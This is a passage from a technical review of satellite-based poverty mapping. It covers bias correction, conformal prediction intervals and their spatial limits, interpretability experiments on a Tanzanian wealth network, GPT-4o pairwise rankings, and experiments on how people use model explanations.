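To estimate a programme's effect, the analyst does this separately in each group. In the running example, the survey would show that predictions are, on average, 2 points too low in the programme's villages and correct elsewhere, so the estimates become 38 and 30. The method works for any kind of prediction error, as long as the surveyed villages are a random sample of the places under study and were not used to train the network. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (2026)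 notes that the method is closely related to difference estimation in survey statistics.

Adding the predictions makes the survey estimate more precise. When N is large, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second average, whose variance is (1 − R²)Var(y)/n. With an R² of 0.75, this is a quarter of the variance without a map, so 100 surveyed villages give the same precision as 400 would without one. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, applied the method to forests and house prices and found gains equivalent to up to 17 times the sample size. In one case, they related US forest cover to elevation using 67,968 map points and 500 ground-truth points. The 95% confidence interval from the map alone missed the true value, while the interval from the combined estimate contained it and was much narrower than the one from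 ground truth alone.

Borrowing the surveyed villages from another region or year can bring the bias back. Rambachan and colleagues show that the estimate then shifts toward the difference between treated and untreated places in the borrowed sample. Their own method can use a borrowed sample because it learns from it how often an image feature appears with each outcome. Suppose dark patches appear in images of 80% of burned fields and 20% of unburned ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. If payments to farmers reduce the share of fields with dark patches by 12 points, they reduced burning by 12/60, or 20 percentage points, provided that burning is equally visible in both samples and the payments don't affect the patches in any other way.

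| Method | Labelled data required | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear calibration | Surveyed places kept out of training | A programme's effect shrinks as much as differences between places do |
| Tweedie's correction | Surveyed places kept out of training | The same, plus normally distributed noise of constant size |
| Penalty during training | Only the training data, but someone must retrain the network | A programme's effect shrinks as much as differences between places do |
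| Prediction-powered inference | A new random sample of the places under study, in both groups | The sample is random and separate from the training data |
| Rambachan and colleagues' ratio | Surveyed places, possibly from elsewhere | The outcome leaves the same traces in both samples |

### Uncertainty figures from the network itself

An officer assessing a single village needs to know how wrong that village's score could be. Researchers can estimate this in several ways. They can train several networks separately, as an ensemble, and use the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. They can also use dropout, which means running one network many times with a random selection of its units switched off each time. Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation*, describe ensembles as a way to capture model uncertainty,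 which more data can reduce. Data uncertainty comes from noise in the data and remains even with more data. To estimate it, they trained networks whose last layer outputs a noise level along with each prediction.

Agreement among the networks in an ensemble is weak evidence that their predictions are accurate. The networks are trained on the same surveys and are given the same images, so they can all make the same mistake. If villages with identical images have true values that range from 10 to 30 and average 20, well-trained networks will all predict 20 for every one of them.

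Quantile regression estimates the range directly. To estimate the 95th percentile of wealth given an image, training applies a penalty of 0.95 for each point by which the estimate is too low and 0.05 for each point by which it is too high. Raising the estimate by a point reduces the penalty by 0.95 for every village above it and adds 0.05 for every village below it. These reductions and increases cancel out when 95% of villages lie below the estimate. Estimating the 5th percentile as well gives a 90% interval. Pettersson and colleagues (2026) train one network for all percentiles by giving it the desired percentile as an input.

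That balance holds for the villages used in training, but a flexible network can fit those villages more closely than it fits new ones. The intervals of Pettersson and colleagues were meant to contain 90% of true values but contained only 79.5% in neighbourhoods not used in training. Kakooei and Daoud (2024), in *Increasing the confidence of predictive uncertainty*, likewise warn that the uncertainty figures of deep networks are often unreliable for poverty estimates. None of these techniques checks the stated frequency against new measurements.

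### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds that step. In its basic form, called split conformal prediction, a team trains the network on some surveyed neighbourhoods and keeps others as a calibration set. With 99 calibration neighbourhoods and a target of 90%, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the size of the error, |y − ŷ|, for each of the 99 neighbourhoods.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
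3. Take the 90th smallest and use it as the margin on both sides of every new prediction.

If the 90th smallest error is 12 points, a prediction of 24 becomes the interval from 12 to 36. If the poverty line is 20, the officer would know that the score alone is not enough to decide whether this village is eligible.

The proof needs only a counting argument. Add the new village's unknown error to the 99 known ones, which makes 100. If the new village is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90%, and in that case the interval contains the true value. For m calibration cases and a permitted miss rate α, the rank to take is (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up. Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, give the resulting guarantee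 for errors without ties:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{interval contains } y) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{m+1}$$

The argument holds regardless of how the network works or the shape of the error distribution. If the network predicts badly, the intervals are wide but still have the right coverage. For a coverage target of 90%, the method needs at least nine calibration cases. With fewer, the interval is infinitely wide.

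The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over villages. A team has only one calibration set, and if its 99 neighbourhoods are independent, the actual coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The guarantee applies to the wealth surveyors would record, so the interval also allows for survey error.

Basic split conformal prediction gives every village the same margin, even where the network's task is much harder. The quantile version starts from the two percentiles that the network predicts, a lower bound l and an upper bound h. For each calibration neighbourhood, it computes

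$$s = \max(l - y,\; y - h)$$

which is the distance by which the true value falls outside the interval, or a negative number if it falls inside. The team again takes the 90th smallest of the 99 values and moves both bounds outward by that amount, or inward if it is negative. If the amount is 3 points, an interval from 14 to 30 becomes 11 to 33, and one from 40 to 44 becomes 37 to 47. Pettersson and colleagues raised coverage from 79.5% to 90.0% in this way.

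### Average coverage can hide poor coverage for some groups

Prediction intervals with a 90% coverage guarantee can still cover the true value much less often for some of the people a programme serves. For example, if the intervals cover the true value in 95% of rural places, which make up 80% of the total, and in 70% of urban places, which make up the other 20%, overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

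Shrinkage causes such gaps even when town and country do not differ. If true and predicted wealth in the running example (mean 30, R² 0.75, margin 12 points) follow a joint normal distribution, the intervals cover 90% of all villages, but about 86% of those with a true score of 10 and only 62% of those at 70. When an interval misses a very poor village, it is nearly always too high, which is the direction of error that leads to exclusion.

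*Spatial Conformal Inference through Localized Quantile Regression* (2024) cites a proof that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible image without further assumptions about the data. However, a team can guarantee 90% coverage for each of a few groups chosen in advance if it calibrates each group separately. For example, with 99 rural and 99 urban calibration neighbourhoods, each group gets its own margin with guaranteed 90% coverage. This requires more ground truth, and dividing the sample too finely leaves some groups with too few cases for a finite interval.

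The groups can also depend on wealth itself. Pettersson and colleagues calibrate separately on neighbourhoods below and above the poverty line, and use the results in rules for allocating aid. To limit how many poor neighbourhoods are wrongly excluded, they take only the calibration neighbourhoods that are poor and adjust the lower bound until it places no more than, say, 5% of them above the line. The limit holds even though a new neighbourhood's true group is unknown, because it applies to whichever neighbourhoods turn out to be poor.

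### When new places differ from the surveyed ones

The counting argument depends on the new village being no different in kind from the calibration villages. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases leaves their joint probabilities unchanged (*Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research*, 2026).

Cases can be exchangeable without being independent. Neighbouring villages tend to have similar errors, but if a team draws both the calibration villages and the new ones at random from the same region, the errors are still exchangeable. Sen and Saha point out that this similarity makes the margin less stable, because 99 related errors carry less information than 99 independent ones.

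Calibrating on a random part of a DHS survey therefore gives valid intervals for other neighbourhoods that the same survey could have drawn. But in a country outside the calibration data, houses of the same size may belong to much poorer families. A war or a single season of drought can also destroy incomes while the buildings stand. Errors in such places are likely to be larger than in the calibration set, so a 90% interval would contain the true value less than 90% of the time. *Gaussian Process Decorrelation for Spatiotemporal Deep Learning-Based Snow Water Equivalent Prediction* (2026) warns that exchangeability may hold only approximately even for snow measurements linked in space and time.

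Sen and Saha measured the loss of coverage with 723 air-pollution monitors in the United States. When they held out monitors at random, coverage was close to the 90% target. When they held out whole states, all four methods they compared fell short, and coverage with their own method averaged 88%. Coverage varied widely between states. Among the 19 regions with enough monitors to examine separately, coverage in the worst third was 74%.

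Weighted versions of conformal prediction are meant to correct this by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. If a new region has more towns than the calibration set, for example, errors from towns count for more when the team sets the margin. This assumes that only the mix of places has changed and that places with the same image still have the same distribution of wealth. It can help in a more urban country but not after a drought that makes people poorer without changing the image.

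Spatial versions of these methods take distance into account. *GeoConformal prediction* (2024) gives each calibration case a weight that falls with its distance from the new place, and assumes that the weighted cases are exchangeable. *Spatial Conformal Inference through Localized Quantile Regression* relies instead on stationarity, the assumption that errors follow the same statistical pattern across the map. Nearby cases are more relevant but fewer. In one simulation by Sen and Saha, all the calibration sites lay in a distant patch, and a distance-weighted method gave infinitely wide intervals for a quarter of the targets.

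Sen and Saha propose predicting each error from the errors at nearby sites and calibrating the intervals on the remaining errors. In simulations with randomly chosen sites, their method produced intervals 35% narrower on average than basic split conformal prediction did. The method's guarantee requires a correct model of how errors at different distances are related and an assumption about the shape of their distribution. Coverage fell to 87% when the targets formed a block with no measured neighbours.

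They also offer a way to predict where coverage will fail, by comparing errors measured in the target region with the margin the method uses. In the worst third of regions, it predicted coverage of 77%, close to the actual 74%. But this check used half of each region's monitors, so it needs the local measurements that a poverty map is supposed to replace. Pettersson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and advise programmes to budget for a small, recent calibration survey in each region where they use the map, and to repeat it as conditions change. If interviewers cannot enter a district, nobody can check the assumptions behind the stated coverage there.

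## Experiments on what poverty-mapping networks respond to

Altering a network's input and running it again is the most direct way to find out what its predictions depend on. For years, few researchers who made poverty maps tried this or any other way of explaining predictions. In *A review of explainable AI*, Hall, Ohlsson and Rögnvaldsson (2022) examined 32 studies that used deep networks to predict survey measures of poverty from satellite images. They rated each study good, middling or poor on nine criteria.

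For transparency, they considered whether an expert could write down the model's equations, follow the reasons for its design and get nearly the same result by retraining it. For interpretability, a study had to describe the finished model understandably, for instance with a well-explained heat map. Deep networks could therefore count as interpretable, even though nobody can follow their whole computation. For explainability, a study also had to explain why the model rated one village poorer than another, or what change in the image would raise a village's score.

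Many of the studies were transparent, though an expert could not have reproduced all of them. Few attempted any interpretation, and even fewer explained their predictions. The explainable models tended to be linear models or simple decision trees. Yeh and colleagues, for example, got the top mark for transparency, a middle mark for interpretability because they showed only a few illustrations of the network's responses, and the lowest mark for explainability. Researchers also rarely checked a finished model against what development specialists already knew. Only Head and colleagues (2017) got full marks for this. They found the approach worked well for wealth but much less well for related outcomes such as access to drinking water.

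These ratings record whether a study offered an explanation, not whether the explanation was right, so a study with a misleading but clearly captioned heat map could have scored well. All three reviewers then helped run the kind of experiments they had found missing.

### The Tanzanian experiments

Sarmadi and colleagues tested the Tanzanian network, which computes a weighted sum of 1,280 features, on images of the 608 survey sites. Each image is 224 × 224 pixels, at 10 m per pixel. On unaltered images, the network had an R² of 0.57 with one image per site and 0.65 with a block of nine.

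They did not retrain the network for these experiments, but they refitted the weighted sum each time they altered the images. The experiments therefore show what information is enough to predict wealth, which may differ from the information the original model used. For example, if the original weights rely on the colour of roads, the new weights can rely on the shape of the roads once the colour is gone. R² may then hardly change, even though the original model would have scored many villages differently on the altered images.

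In the shuffling tests, Sarmadi and colleagues cut each image into square tiles and put the tiles back in random order. This mostly preserves anything smaller than a tile but breaks up larger structures such as street grids. Accuracy began to fall when the tiles were about 10 pixels (100 m) wide for single images and about 60 pixels (600 m) wide for blocks of nine images, a difference that surprised them. Predictions were poor with single-pixel tiles, which preserve only the mix of colours. The researchers conclude that structures of 100 to 600 m matter. However, shuffling also adds straight seams to the image, about twenty in each direction when the tiles are 100 m wide. A network that responds to roads may also respond to these seams, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

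The researchers also filtered the images by level of detail. Even mild blurring, which removes fine detail, ruined the predictions. Removing coarse detail did little harm until only details of one or two pixels remained. With only details of two to three pixels, or 20 to 30 m, the predictions were almost as accurate as with the full image. Large buildings are that size, but the sharp edges of much larger objects also count as fine detail. For example, the boundary of a field 500 m wide survives a filter that removes the field's overall brightness. The filter tests therefore suggest that the predictions depend on sharp edges in general, which most likely come from buildings and roads.

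The two sets of results are compatible. Fine edges seem to be enough to predict wealth as long as edges within the same 100 m or so keep their relative positions.

For the colour tests, the researchers sorted pixels into three groups: light brown (probably dry land), dark brown (mountains, buildings or other infrastructure) and bluish green (vegetation and water). Keeping colour only in the light brown pixels changed accuracy very little. Turning two of the three groups a uniform grey reduced accuracy more, but still surprisingly little. The researchers take this as evidence that roof material is not very important. They add that it would be hard to see anyway, since many roofs are smaller than a 10 m pixel. Roofs may well matter in sharper images. Greyed-out pixels also leave a silhouette, so the network could still respond to the layout of a settlement without the colour of its roofs.

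The network was trained only on real images, and no real place looks like a shuffled, filtered or half-grey one. A fall in accuracy could therefore mean that the alteration removed information about wealth, or that the network's features behave erratically on unfamiliar images. Refitting the weighted sum only partly solves this problem, because the 53 layers before it stay the same. Retraining the whole network on altered images would better test what information they contain, but would no longer test the original network. Results are easier to interpret when accuracy stays high, because the network must still be extracting enough information from what remains. The best-supported findings are therefore that fine detail is sufficient and that most of the colour is unnecessary.

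### What the heat maps showed

Sarmadi and colleagues then drew heat maps with occlusion and three other attribution methods. Grad-CAM uses the last layer of image filters to show how much each region contributes to the output. Guided backpropagation traces the output back to individual pixels and discards negative signals along the way. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from these two methods.

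On visual inspection, none of the maps gave a convincing explanation. Grad-CAM highlighted buildings only some of the time, and it also highlighted several patches of open ocean in the image of the site whose published coordinates lay in the sea. Guided Grad-CAM most consistently marked human infrastructure and ignored blue water.

The researchers became more hopeful when they added up the values in each map and compared the totals with the network's output. The correlation was 0.99 for Grad-CAM, 0.89 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.79 for guided backpropagation. They note that the first figure is to be expected, and a short calculation shows why. In this type of network, each feature z is the average of a grid of N local values A(u), one for each region u of the image. The predicted wealth is then

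$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_k w_k z_k = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \sum_k w_k A_k(u)$$

Grad-CAM displays the inner sum for each region, up to a constant factor and usually with negative values set to zero. Adding up the regions therefore gives the score, apart from the constant b and the negative values. A high correlation between this total and the score follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence that the highlighted regions make sense. Dropping the negative values might also explain why the ocean is highlighted, because a patch that raises the score slightly appears on the map even if the rest of the image lowers it much more.

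The correlation for Guided Grad-CAM is weak evidence, even though it does not follow from the formula. Images of towns contain more edges and get higher wealth predictions than images of farmland, so the total output of a simple edge detector would probably correlate with predicted wealth too.

A 2018 test makes this worry more serious. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the heat maps. Randomising the weights destroys what a network has learned, so its heat maps should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation and from Guided Grad-CAM, which Sarmadi and colleagues considered the most promising method, stayed much the same when the upper layers were random, and resembled the output of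 an edge detector.

Later research has weakened the case for the randomisation test but has not vindicated the methods that failed it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the failures came from the choice of images and tasks. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps can pass easily, so passing does not prove that an explanation is good. They also showed that maps made before and after randomisation should be somewhat similar, because strong signals from the lower layers often remain strong after the upper layers become random. Sarmadi and colleagues did not report a randomisation test, though running one on the Tanzanian network would take little computation.

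The research team also used feature visualisation, which starts from random pixels and adjusts them to maximise the predicted wealth. Three random starts produced three pictures that resemble a city, with straight main streets, curving smaller ones and dots like buildings. In *How AI sees the world*, an article in The Conversation about this work, the team warns that such pictures may not match human interpretations. The pictures also show an extreme that exists nowhere, so they give little guidance on what separates a village just below a poverty line from one just above it.

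The researchers conclude that the prediction depends on how many small details, such as roads and buildings, an image contains. This fits most of their results, though none of the experiments counted roads or buildings directly. It would also explain why the model loses little accuracy over time. When they fitted the weighted sum to wealth surveyed in 2003–2008, it predicted wealth in 2015–2017 with an R² of 0.69, compared with 0.73 for a sum fitted to the later surveys. The accuracy holds up because either the visible features or the ranking of places by wealth changes slowly.

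### Newer models

Since 2025, much of this research has moved to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a large model computes in advance for every place. Google's AlphaEarth Foundations provides 64 numbers a year for each 10 m pixel on land, and researchers can fit a regression to these instead of training their own network.

Researchers examine embeddings with probes, simple models that estimate a known quantity from the embedding's numbers. In *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026), a study of farmland, probes recovered an index of moisture with an R² of 0.93 and an index of bare soil with 0.92, but the timing of peak plant growth with only 0.23. One of the embedding's numbers, A38, was the closest match for both moisture (a correlation of −0.72) and bare soil (0.68). *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (Garcés-Gómez and Portilla-Cabrera, 2026)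 found that some of the numbers relate to one type of land cover while others relate to many.

The 64 numbers also carry overlapping information. *NeurEO* (2026) found fewer than ten effectively independent dimensions among them in a small test on sites in the United Kingdom. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to separate the overlapping meanings with a second network, which rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a much larger set.

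None of these studies deals with poverty. A probe can only show that an embedding contains certain information, and a wealth model built on AlphaEarth might not use the information about moisture. To find out, researchers would have to alter or remove it and check whether predicted wealth changes.

In *Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping*, Murugaboopathy, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) asked a language model to describe African neighbourhoods from only the place name, coordinates and survey year. A regression that predicted wealth from these descriptions reached an R² of 0.668, compared with 0.634 for a transformer that used satellite images and 0.765 for the two combined. General knowledge about a place therefore predicts its wealth about as well as its image does. The image model may also have learned to recognise countries or regions, because its R² dropped to 0.446 in countries left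 out of training.

*SatBLIP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates captions for satellite images of rural areas in the United States, mentioning details such as roof condition and street width, and uses them to predict a county's social vulnerability. The captions are readable, but the model converts them into 512 learned numbers before making a prediction, which makes that step as hard to interpret as the Tanzanian network's 1,280 features. Wu and colleagues used SHAP to find the most influential of these numbers and inferred the meaning of each from the five captions most associated with it.

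### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks researchers should stop trying to explain such models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation cannot match a complicated model perfectly, because an explanation that did would be the model itself. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, the user does not know which cases make up the other 10%.

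Rudin also denies that accuracy requires complexity. With limited and noisy data, many models predict about equally well, and a simple one is probably among them. In her best-known example, a few rules based mainly on age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. People who can follow a model can find and correct mistakes in its data, which may make it more accurate. She proposes that nobody use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

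Poverty maps partly fit this argument, because the stakes are high and a few hundred noisy survey averages cannot identify one best model. But Rudin makes the claim about accuracy most confidently for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests, and a pixel has no meaning by itself. Yeh and colleagues saw an "apparent performance-interpretability tradeoff" in satellite mapping.

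In *Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images* (2020), Ayush, Uzkent and colleagues tried to make poverty predictions interpretable without losing accuracy. They used a detector to count objects such as buildings, trucks and cars in images with 30 cm resolution, and predicted village poverty in Uganda from the counts. The squared correlation between predicted and measured poverty was 0.539, 31% higher than for earlier, less interpretable methods. A follow-up, *Efficient Poverty Mapping using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), specifies that poverty here means consumption.

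However, their model is only partly interpretable. The detector is a deep network, and boosted trees combine its counts, so the researchers still needed SHAP to explain the result. The advantage is that anyone can check a count against the image and see, for example, whether the detector mistook market stalls for trucks, which isn't possible with an unlabeled feature inside a deep network.

In *Multivariate random forest prediction of poverty and malnutrition prevalence*, Browne, Matteson and colleagues (2021) predicted the share of poor households in neighbourhoods of 11 countries from open data on location, remoteness, vegetation, weather, food prices and conflict, without using image features. Their random forest averages 2,000 decision trees, each up to four questions deep. No one could follow the whole computation, because the trees can have up to 32,000 end points in total, but every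 question is about a named quantity.

For asset poverty, the forest had an r² of 0.58 when the researchers pooled all the surveys, compared with the 0.59 and 0.67 they cite for two deep-learning studies. Within single surveys, its r² averaged 0.44, while other deep-learning studies reported values from 0.51 to 0.75. The comparison is rough because the surveys and definitions of poverty differ. But the forest seems to have been less accurate within single countries, which is where a national programme has to tell places apart.

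### Why importance depends on the list of features

Browne and colleagues also ranked their features. Each question in a tree splits the neighbourhoods into two groups, and a feature's importance is how much its splits reduce the variation in poverty, averaged over the forest. Location and remoteness were by far the most important. The researchers infer that the forest mostly predicts the average poverty that earlier surveys found nearby. This is useful for an aid officer to know, because such a model will miss a recent disaster.

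Food prices and conflict hardly seemed to matter, but the way Browne and colleagues prepared the data may explain this. They counted violent events for each country as a whole, so every neighbourhood in a survey had the same value, which could not help to distinguish its poor neighbourhoods from its richer ones. They also dropped food prices that were missing for too many neighbourhoods, and many markets were far from the places surveyed. They acknowledge these problems and add that surveyors may have avoided areas of conflict.

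Features can also substitute for each other, so an importance ranking describes only one model with one list of inputs. Suppose remote villages are poor and have few trucks. A model with data on both distance and trucks will mostly use whichever tracks poverty more closely. If researchers remove distance, trucks take on its importance, although nothing in the villages has changed. Trucks ranked first in the study by Ayush and colleagues, but the Tanzanian network predicted wealth fairly well from images too coarse to show a single vehicle.

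The University of Edinburgh's *Using Earth observation and machine learning for poverty mapping* notes that models with predefined features often depend on local expertise and are hard to apply over large areas.

### Ranking villages with a language model

A general-purpose language model needs no list of measurements, only instructions. Sarmadi, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level*, showed GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, every possible pair of images from the 608 Tanzanian sites and asked which place was wealthier. They turned the 157,771 usable answers into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each site a strength π such that

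$$P(i \text{ is judged wealthier than } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

GPT-4o's answers were consistent. It rated A above B, B above C and C above A only about 2% as often as random answers would have. But the ranking was only moderately accurate. Its rank correlation with surveyed wealth was 0.56, compared with 0.78 for the Tanzanian network and 0.59 for a random forest using features that development experts had identified. *Human bias and CNNs' superior insights in satellite based poverty mapping* (Sarmadi, Wahab and colleagues, 2024) had compared this forest with the experts' own judgements. GPT-4o was better than the forest at picking out the poorest fifth of sites, but worse than the network.

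The prompt influenced what GPT-4o looked for. When the researchers simply asked which image showed the wealthier place, its answers were unreliable, so they told it to consider the quality of buildings and roads, the number of floors, greenery, and amenities such as power lines. Some of the sites it wrongly ranked as poor were dense neighbourhoods with little greenery. The instruction to treat greenery as a sign of wealth may have caused these errors, as a badly chosen feature could.

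The researchers call their approach far more explainable than a conventional network because one can ask a language model for its reasons. However, they did not collect any reasons, and they acknowledge that such reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Image order also had a small effect, which a written reason would be unlikely to mention. GPT-4o chose the first image in 51% of cases. The researchers treat this as insignificant, even though their own test gives a probability of about 10⁻²² that chance would produce such a gap.

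| Model | Outcome | Accuracy | Accuracy of the methods it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counts | Consumption in Uganda | r² of 0.54 | About 0.41 |
| Random forest on open data | Asset poverty in 11 countries | r² of 0.58 pooled, 0.44 within surveys | 0.59 and 0.67 pooled, 0.51 to 0.75 within surveys |
| Random forest on experts' features | Wealth ranking of 608 Tanzanian sites | Rank correlation of 0.59 | 0.78 |
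| GPT-4o | Wealth ranking of the same sites | Rank correlation of 0.56 | 0.78 |

Object counts predicted village poverty in Uganda better than earlier, less interpretable methods, but in Tanzania the deep network was clearly more accurate than either alternative. Part of its lead may come from its images, which were less sharp but covered a larger area. GPT-4o also had no training on Tanzanian surveys, and newer language models may do better. Rudin's condition that an interpretable model performs as well was met in Uganda but not in Tanzania, and even in Uganda a deep network was needed to count the objects. Her objection to explanations has more support, since the heat maps of the Tanzanian network did not reliably explain its scores.

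## Experiments on whether people can judge predictions and use explanations

An officer who learns little from a heat map can still look at the satellite image and judge whether the score seems plausible. In their 2024 study of human bias, Sarmadi and colleagues tested how well people do this by asking 102 development experts to rate the wealth of the 608 Tanzanian survey sites from images alone. Half had a PhD, and half had more than ten years of fieldwork in sub-Saharan Africa.

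### Experts rating villages from above

The experts viewed randomly chosen images on a web page where they could zoom and pan. These images were far sharper than the network's, with pixels of about 0.6 m instead of 10 m. The experts put each site into one of five wealth classes, from poorest to richest. The ground truth was the average wealth class of the households surveyed at the site, with a mean of about 21 households per site.

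The researchers gave the same task to the deep network, a random forest and a logistic regression, which bases its prediction on a weighted sum. The random forest and the logistic regression used features such as building density, roofing material and road width, which people had scored by hand from the sharp images.

Accuracy, the share of sites put in the right class, can flatter a rater who favours common classes. If 30% of sites are in the second-poorest class, someone who gives that rating to every site is right 30% of the time without telling any two sites apart. The researchers therefore also computed the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a site is in the poorest class, it is

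$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect "yes" and "no" answers. In a programme for the poorest sites, FP would count inclusion errors and FN would count exclusion errors. Perfect ratings give an MCC of 1, and random ratings give about 0. A more general formula covers all five classes.

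| Rater | Accuracy | Within one class | MCC, five classes | MCC, poorest class against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression on hand-scored features | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Random forest on hand-scored features | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Deep network | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Random guessing | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

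The experts did no better than chance on the five-class MCC. They had some ability to tell poorer sites from richer ones, with an MCC of 0.19 for separating the two poorest classes from the other three, but the network scored 0.53 on the same task. Nobody was good at identifying the very poorest sites, which matter most to many aid programmes.

The experts gave too many ratings near the middle of the scale and leaned towards the poor side. Psychologists have documented this tendency towards the middle since 1910, and one experiment found that it persists even when people know that all options are equally common. It resembles the shrinkage in a network's predictions and may have a similar cause, since an unsure rater who chooses the middle class is at most two classes off.

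Sarmadi and colleagues found that the experts' ratings depended mainly on building density, greenery, road coverage and roof condition. Building density and greenery were also the two most useful features for predicting surveyed wealth. The researchers conclude that people can recognise relevant features but combine them badly. However, the models had learned how to weight each feature from surveyed sites, and the experts might have done better if they had first studied some images labelled with surveyed wealth.

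The comparison with the network was also uneven. Because the DHS shifts its published coordinates, the researchers had to estimate each site's true location, and some experts probably rated a place that no one had surveyed. The network's input covered a block 6.7 km across, which is more likely to include the true village than the much smaller area in an expert's image. But wrong locations can't explain why the random forest beat the experts, because its features came from the same images the experts saw.

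The results give an officer little reason to overrule a score just because the village looks richer or poorer than predicted. When an expert and the network chose the same class, they were both right or both wrong, so the network's lead of 23 percentage points means it was right more often where they disagreed. An officer may still catch obvious faults, such as an image of open water, and someone who has visited the village knows things that no image shows. The study tested neither situation, and the experts never saw the network's predictions.

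### Liking, trust, understanding and accuracy

An explanation might help the officer more than the image does. In experiments, "help" can mean that people like the explanation, trust the model more because of it, understand the model well enough to predict its output, or make more accurate decisions. One of these can improve without the others.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, measured three of these outcomes separately. They asked 236 people online to estimate house prices with a model's help and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received only the model's prediction. A second also received an importance score for each feature. A third received a counterfactual, an example of how the house would have to differ for the predicted price to cross some threshold. The fourth received an interval counterfactual, which gives a range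 for each input feature, such as floor area, instead of a single value.

People who received interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than people who received only the prediction. But they were no better at guessing what the model would predict for a new house, so this test gave no sign that they understood it better. They were also more willing to let the model decide for them, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. An officer deciding about an unsurveyed village will usually be missing facts too.

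The experiment does not establish the abstract's claim that interval counterfactuals were clearly superior to the other explanations. Interval counterfactuals reduced error by an estimated 0.164 on the scale of the statistical model, and single counterfactuals by 0.123. Only interval counterfactuals differed significantly from no explanation, but they did not differ significantly from single counterfactuals.

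*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's subjective ratings of AI support did not predict how well they performed with it. Designs that forced people to think, for example by making them answer before they saw the model's suggestion, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked these designs less.

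### Explained advice compared with unexplained advice

To measure what an explanation adds, an experiment needs a group that receives the same predictions without it. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, summarises a meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers in which people performed better overall when they had AI advice with explanations, more so with text than with tabular data. An improvement over people working alone could come entirely from the predictions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. In its two-choice task, predictions tended to help, but explanations brought no further gain.

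Two later experiments with professionals did find a gain. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) randomly gave participants a model's score either alone or with a heat map. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The main outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on cases with a defect or lesion and cases without one.

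| Outcome | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers with heat maps became better at recognising both right and wrong predictions, and 73% of them outperformed the model alone. They took no longer to decide, at about five seconds per image. Radiologists with heat maps agreed more often with both right and wrong predictions, although the increase for wrong ones may be due to chance. They still became more accurate overall, because most of the predictions they followed were right. They found no more lesions than radiologists without heat maps but raised fewer false alarms.

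One can calculate when greater agreement pays off. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, people follow right predictions at a rate *F*, and they overrule wrong ones at a rate *O*, then in a yes-or-no task

$$\text{accuracy} = aF + (1-a)\,O$$

For the radiologists, heat maps raised *F* by 9.7 percentage points and lowered *O* by 6.9. If these changes were the same for any model, heat maps would improve decisions whenever the model was right in more than 42% of cases. A useful model easily exceeds this rate on average, but it may not do so everywhere. If drought left the model right about only 30% of the villages in a district, the same changes would lower an officer's accuracy there by about 2 percentage points.

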